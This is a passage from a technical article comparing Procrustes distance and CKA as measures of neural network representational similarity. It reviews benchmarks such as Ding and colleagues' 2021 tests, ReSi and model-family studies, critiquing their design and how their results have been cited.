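A correlation below 1 can therefore mean that a score misses a real difference, or that it detects one that accuracy doesn't show. The procedure cannot distinguish these cases with a single function, which is why Ding and colleagues want high correlations across many. But their paper tests only a few functions. The BERT layer and deletion tests use two probing tasks in total, and the decoding theory for CKA and Procrustes distance does not directly apply to their probes, which are linear classifiers.

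Other researchers had earlier proposed defining the dissimilarity of two representations as their difference in accuracy on a few probes, without using geometry. Ding and colleagues reject this because a small set of probes may miss some differences. For example, the fine-tuned BERTs in the HANS benchmark have nearly equal accuracy on ordinary data but very different accuracy on HANS. The same objection applies, less strongly, to using a small set of probes to judge the geometric scores.

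### Deleting the smallest components first

Most of Procrustes distance's lead over CKA on language comes from the deletion benchmark, and the benchmark's design affects the result. It deletes components starting with the smallest, which is the change that CKA responds to least and canonical correlation measures most directly. When a layer loses some of its components, the canonical correlations between the original and the copy are 1 for the components that remain and 0 for the rest, so their mean is the share of components kept. PWCCA, a weighted version of that mean, came first on this benchmark.

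Deleting the largest components first would favor CKA's weighting, since CKA falls steeply when a layer loses its leading component, as in Raju's experiment. Ding and colleagues did not test deletion in that order, so their data can't settle whether probe accuracy would have followed CKA's steep fall or the gentler one in NBS. Networks also don't usually differ by clean deletion. Separately trained BERTs, for example, differ in both their large and small components.

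The benchmark can be defended against the charge that it is rigged against CKA. The probe's accuracy fell from 80% to 63%, and a score that barely moves during that drop fails to reflect a change that users would care about. Half of the 14 versions also fall in the range where CKA begins to change, with at least 650 of the 768 components deleted. An evenly spaced grid of truncations would have had more versions in the range where CKA is nearly flat.

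The benchmark establishes only that Procrustes distance is the better guide if a user's networks differ because one has lost information in low-variance directions. The HANS results at layers 8 to 12 are the stronger evidence that such cases arise without being engineered, since those networks differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

### Limits of the image tests

The shortage of inputs that ruled out PWCCA for the ResNets also inflates the plain formulas for CKA and NBS, as with the random tables that Murphy and colleagues compared. Ding and colleagues did not correct for this. The layers of a ResNet generally differ in width, so the inflation differs between layers, and some of the distance from the reference measured in the layer-depth test may reflect width. We don't know whether this helped or hurt either score, but it is another reason not to draw conclusions from a difference of 0.009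 on SVHN.

Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cover only a handful of model variations and behaviors. They suggest extending the benchmarks to networks trained on more or less data, on shuffled labels, or with different architectures.

### How the result traveled

Later papers have often cited the result in a stronger form. Klabunde and colleagues summarize it as showing that Procrustes distance generally correlates better with functional behavior than CKA and PWCCA do. That matches the averages for the language tests but not most of the individual tests, where CKA scores slightly higher under Spearman's correlation. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022), a study of meta-learning (training a network so that it learns new tasks quickly), adopted Procrustes distance because of these findings. It describes the distance as more robust than SVCCA, PWCCA and CKA because it responds to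 changes that affect behavior (sensitivity) and not to changes that don't (specificity). However, Ding and colleagues did not test SVCCA, which, like PWCCA, is based on canonical correlations, and CKA did better than Procrustes distance in their specificity test.

The caption of their own summary table is more modest. It describes Procrustes as "more consistent and often close to the leader".

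## Whether later tests favor Procrustes distance or CKA

Procrustes distance did slightly better than CKA overall in the 2021 tests, with most of its lead coming from one benchmark. Later researchers judged the two measures by other standards, such as whether two networks make the same predictions or belong to the same family of models. CKA does better on some of these, Procrustes does better on others, and on several the gap is too small to matter.

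### Deleting neurons instead of components

Hayne, Jung and Carter, in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* (2024), extended the 2021 tests to the high-dimensional layers of convolutional networks. They deleted neurons from the linear layers of networks trained on ImageNet and checked how well each score tracked the resulting changes in function. Klabunde and colleagues report in their survey that Procrustes distance and CKA both tracked these changes better than measures based on canonical correlation. This result doesn't favor either Procrustes distance or CKA over the other.

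CKA and Procrustes distance probably disagree less about neuron deletion than about component deletion. A neuron usually contributes to many principal components, both large and small. Deleting a random half of the neurons in a wide layer leaves a kernel matrix close to half the original, by the same law of large numbers that makes Procrustes distance converge as more neurons are recorded. CKA and the normalized Procrustes distance don't depend on the kernel matrix's overall scale, so both barely change.

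### The ReSi benchmark

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran six tests on 24 similarity measures, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images.

Two of the tests use predictions as the standard. For each architecture and dataset, the researchers trained or fine-tuned ten networks that differed only in their random seeds. They then correlated the similarity of each pair with the pair's difference in accuracy or in outputs. They measured output difference by the share of inputs the two networks classify differently and by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their class probabilities. Unlike the accuracy gap used in the 2021 tests, these output measures can distinguish a network that repeats a reference network's mistakes from an equally accurate one that makes different ones.

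Three tests compare groups of five networks that should differ by design:

- In label randomization, some groups learn from partly or wholly random labels.
- In the shortcut test, the training data contain an artificial clue to the answer, such as a colored dot in an image, and the clue is more reliable for some groups than for others.
- In the augmentation test, the groups see different amounts of distorted training data.

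A good score should rate two networks from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. ReSi measures this by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation. With three groups of five networks, a random score would get about 0.29, the share of pairs from the same group.

The sixth test checks whether layers of one network look less similar the farther apart they are. It is the only test that uses layers other than the last.

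The table gives results for one network per domain, with Procrustes first and CKA second in each cell. GraphSAGE is a network for linked items, here photographs from Flickr. The first, second and last rows are Spearman correlations, and the others are areas under the curve.

| Test (Procrustes / CKA) | GraphSAGE on Flickr | BERT on SST-2 | ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.28 / 0.27 | −0.14 / −0.06 | 0.21 / 0.36 |
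| Output difference (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.48 | 0.24 / 0.30 |
| Label randomization | 0.43 / 0.66 | 0.49 / 0.59 | 0.72 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.38 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.71 / 0.90 |
| Layer order | 0.98 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.55 / 0.87 |

CKA is ahead in ten of these 18 comparisons, Procrustes in six, and two are ties.

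Across all tests, linear CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Procrustes distance ranked in the top half in every domain, and no measure was best everywhere. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on pairwise distances. For vision, they recommend Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbors in both representations. For graphs, they prefer neighbor-based measures in general.

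The accuracy test is the least informative. Networks that differ only in their seed have similar accuracy, so there is little variation for a score to predict. Across seven architectures on ImageNet-100, the correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.21 for Procrustes and from −0.26 to 0.36 for CKA. The benchmark's cutoff for significance is also too low. Ten networks form 45 pairs, and the benchmark marks correlations as significant from about 0.29, the 5% cutoff for 45 independent observations, but pairs that share a network are not independent.

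ReSi also includes the unnormalized Procrustes distance, and normalization changed the results a great deal. On label randomization for BERT and SST-2, the unnormalized distance scored 0.86, against 0.49 for the normalized distance and 0.59 for CKA. Networks that memorize random labels apparently differ from the others partly in the size of their activations, which the normalized distance and CKA discard. But discarding size helped on the output test for GraphSAGE, where the normalized distance had a correlation of 0.63 and the unnormalized one −0.18.

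### How large CKA's lead is for language

A measure can rank first among 24 by avoiding bad results and still lose many individual comparisons with Procrustes. The next table therefore compares the two scores directly on all the language models in ReSi: BERT, its variant ALBERT and the newer SmolLM2. It counts which score did better for each model and dataset, using the activations of the token that feeds the final classifier or, for SmolLM2, of the last prompt token.

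| Test | CKA ahead | Procrustes ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Output difference (Jensen–Shannon) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Label randomization | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shortcuts | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Augmentation | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer order | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 15 | 3 |

The total is almost even, and many of the margins are tiny, but the results differ by type of test. CKA did better in nine of the 12 comparisons based on predictions. Procrustes did better in 12 of the 22 based on how the researchers trained the networks or on layer order, while CKA did better in seven. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens, CKA also led in seven of eight output comparisons for BERT and ALBERT. These results give some reason to prefer CKA for a score that follows predictions on ordinary data, and a weaker reason to prefer Procrustes for detecting a difference in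 training.

The graph results differ more sharply by test, even within one dataset. On OGBN-Arxiv, a network of citations between scientific papers, CKA separated the augmentation groups almost perfectly for all three architectures (0.99 to 1.00), while Procrustes scored 0.72 to 0.74. But for GraphSAGE on the same dataset, CKA's correlation with layer distance was only 0.46, against 0.99 for Procrustes.

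### Telling model families apart

Another standard is whether a score is higher for models built in the same way. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) sorted 35 vision models trained on ImageNet into six families by architecture and by whether training used labels. They measured the separation between families by d′ ("d-prime"), the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by a pooled standard deviation.

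Representational similarity analysis (RSA) had a d′ of 3.95. Soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons instead of rotating the whole space, had 3.59, Procrustes had 3.03 and unrestricted linear regression had 2.02. The study did not include CKA, but a follow-up by the same group did. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports a d′ of 3.91 for linear CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes, and 1.55 and 1.02 for the two measures based on canonical correlation.

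This is the widest margin in CKA's favor among the later studies, but the study's "Procrustes" score is not the Procrustes distance. Wu and colleagues fit the rotation on four fifths of the images and apply it to the rest. They then correlate each neuron with its rotated counterpart and average over neurons. Every neuron therefore counts equally, however little it varies, and rotating the target representation can change the score.

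The rectangle and the square from the first section show how. After the best rotation, each column of the rectangle is proportional to a column of the square, so the average correlation is 1. If we turn the square by 45°, each of its neurons mixes the two original activity patterns equally, while the matching neuron of the aligned rectangle mixes them two to one. The average correlation falls to 3/√10 ≈ 0.949, while NBS is 0.949 both before and after the turn. This example leaves out the cross-validation because four inputs are too few for it. It is hard to say whether the real Procrustes distance would have separated the families better or worse, and we can't tell by comparing 3.91 with 2.96.

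Reporting the d′ values to two decimals also overstates their precision. Four of the six families have only four models, so each of their within-family averages covers six pairs. In the 2025 study, soft matching did clearly better than Procrustes on d′ but almost the same on a second measure, the probability that a random within-family pair scores higher than a random between-family pair (0.899 against 0.898).

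In the follow-up study, Wu and colleagues also used functional MRI responses to 1,000 images, recorded from ten visual regions in four people. They tested whether each score rated the same region in two people as more similar than two different regions. Scores that compare representations without fitting a map, such as RSA and CKA, best recovered the known order of the regions from early to late vision. Soft matching came next, and scores with more flexible maps did worse. On the vision models, though, CKA was less consistent than soft matching: its pattern of similarities between models changed more with the depth of the chosen layers.

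Family membership is a debatable standard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it rests on human intuition and that models from different families may sometimes converge on similar representations. For example, when their follow-up combined all the scores into one network of similarities, models trained without labels formed their own cluster, whether they were convolutional networks or transformers.

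The standard also conflicts with the one from 2021. Suppose a convolutional network and a transformer give the same answers to every image. A specific score in Ding and colleagues' sense should place them close together, unless they differ on some other task. On the family test, a score does better if it places them far apart. CKA can therefore do better than Procrustes on one test and worse on the other without contradiction.

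### Agreement on vowels

Khaous and Wisniewski's vowel study found that CKA and Procrustes distance mostly agree. It also ranked the 27 speech representations by RSA, which agreed with each of the two scores more closely than they agreed with each other. Over all 27 representations, RSA's rank correlation was 0.969 with CKA and 0.967 with Procrustes distance. Over the 16 trained and spectral ones, it was 0.868 with CKA and 0.909 with Procrustes distance. In English alone, RSA was much closer to CKA (0.856) than to Procrustes distance (0.635).

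CKA and NBS can disagree less here than in most comparisons of layers, because the representations have few dimensions. A representation matrix with one row per vowel category has between 5 and 28 rows, so it has at most 27 dimensions after centering, and the acoustic reference has two. The pairs on which CKA and NBS diverge most, such as a layer before and after it loses a long tail of weak directions, need far more dimensions.

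Khaous and Wisniewski argue that the choice of score matters less than choices that researchers seldom report. To test this, they tracked the gap in RSA score between pretrained models and simple spectral features, which was 0.0545 for English. When two analysts each picked five vowel categories at random, their gaps differed by 0.146 on average. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03, so coarse categories make weak models look better than they are.

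The choice of layer had a similar effect. Researchers often report each model at its best layer, which gives a model with many layers more chances to score well than a baseline with only one layer. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that this selection accounted for 46% of the reported margin. When they compared models at matched relative depth, the margin did not hold in any of the 32 paired comparisons.

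The three scores agreed only while certain options stayed fixed. RSA doesn't specify which distance to use, and the study's version of Procrustes requires choosing how many dimensions to keep before alignment. Switching between two distance conventions changed the conclusion in four of the five combinations of dimension and domain tested, and the changes went in both directions.

### Why the verdicts differ

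Much of the disagreement comes from the kind of function a study measures. Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance at the last layer of BERT followed differences in accuracy on HANS much better than CKA did. ReSi also used the last layer of BERTs fine-tuned on MNLI, but it compared their outputs on ordinary MNLI sentences, where CKA had a correlation of 0.30 and Procrustes 0.26.

Procrustes distance probably leads on HANS because the relevant differences there lie in small components. The same reasoning would also explain CKA's small lead here, since the final classifier for MNLI uses at most three directions of the last layer, and those are probably the dominant ones. ReSi does not report the variances of its layers, so this explanation is a conjecture.

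The decoding theory also suggests that the favored measure depends on what a study tests. Harvey and colleagues showed that readouts can be close on average even when the Procrustes distance is large. A study that measures readouts of the main directions will therefore find that Procrustes distance sometimes picks up differences that don't affect those readouts. If the task instead depends on weak directions, the study will find that CKA misses differences that affect the task.

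The results also depend on how the networks come to differ, even in tests that don't delete components or neurons. Training on random labels can change the overall size of the activations, which gives the unnormalized distance an advantage over the other two scores. Changing only the random seed leaves the differences between networks small and uncontrolled, so correlations are weak and the order of the scores is unstable.

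The studies also compare different pairs of networks. ReSi computed correlations over all pairs, including pairs of inaccurate networks that fail in different ways. Ding and colleagues avoided such pairs by measuring distances only from the most accurate network.

### Which results apply to large current models

Most of these tests used networks that are small by current standards. The family studies used image encoders trained on ImageNet, the neuron-deletion study used convolutional networks, and most of the language results come from BERT and ALBERT. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, is the largest language model in ReSi and the only one that generates text. The table gives all of SmolLM2's results, but the researchers did not run the augmentation test on it.

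| SmolLM2-1.7B | MNLI: Procrustes | MNLI: CKA | SST-2: Procrustes | SST-2: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Output difference (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Output difference (disagreement) | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Label randomization | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Layer order | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

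Procrustes distance tracks differences in output better than CKA on MNLI but worse on SST-2. The shortcut test also favors Procrustes on MNLI and CKA on SST-2. With ten networks per dataset, these gaps are uncertain, but they don't support the general advice that CKA is better for language models. They also don't quite fit the idea that CKA does well wherever a classifier with a few outputs takes the last layer as input.

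The test is also narrow. All the SmolLM2 networks are copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned for 500 steps to classify sentences, and every row of the table except the last uses only the last layer. This is much closer to comparing several fine-tuned versions of one large model than to comparing two large models that different companies pretrained separately, or to following a representation through the middle layers while a model writes a long answer.

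The formulas for the two scores, the bounds between them and the conditions for a reversal depend only on the activations, so they apply to models of any size, unlike these rankings. A larger model's activations can fill more dimensions, which leaves more room for the scores to disagree. The chat versions of LLaMA-2, where CKA mostly reflected three principal components, suggest that such disagreement can happen in practice.
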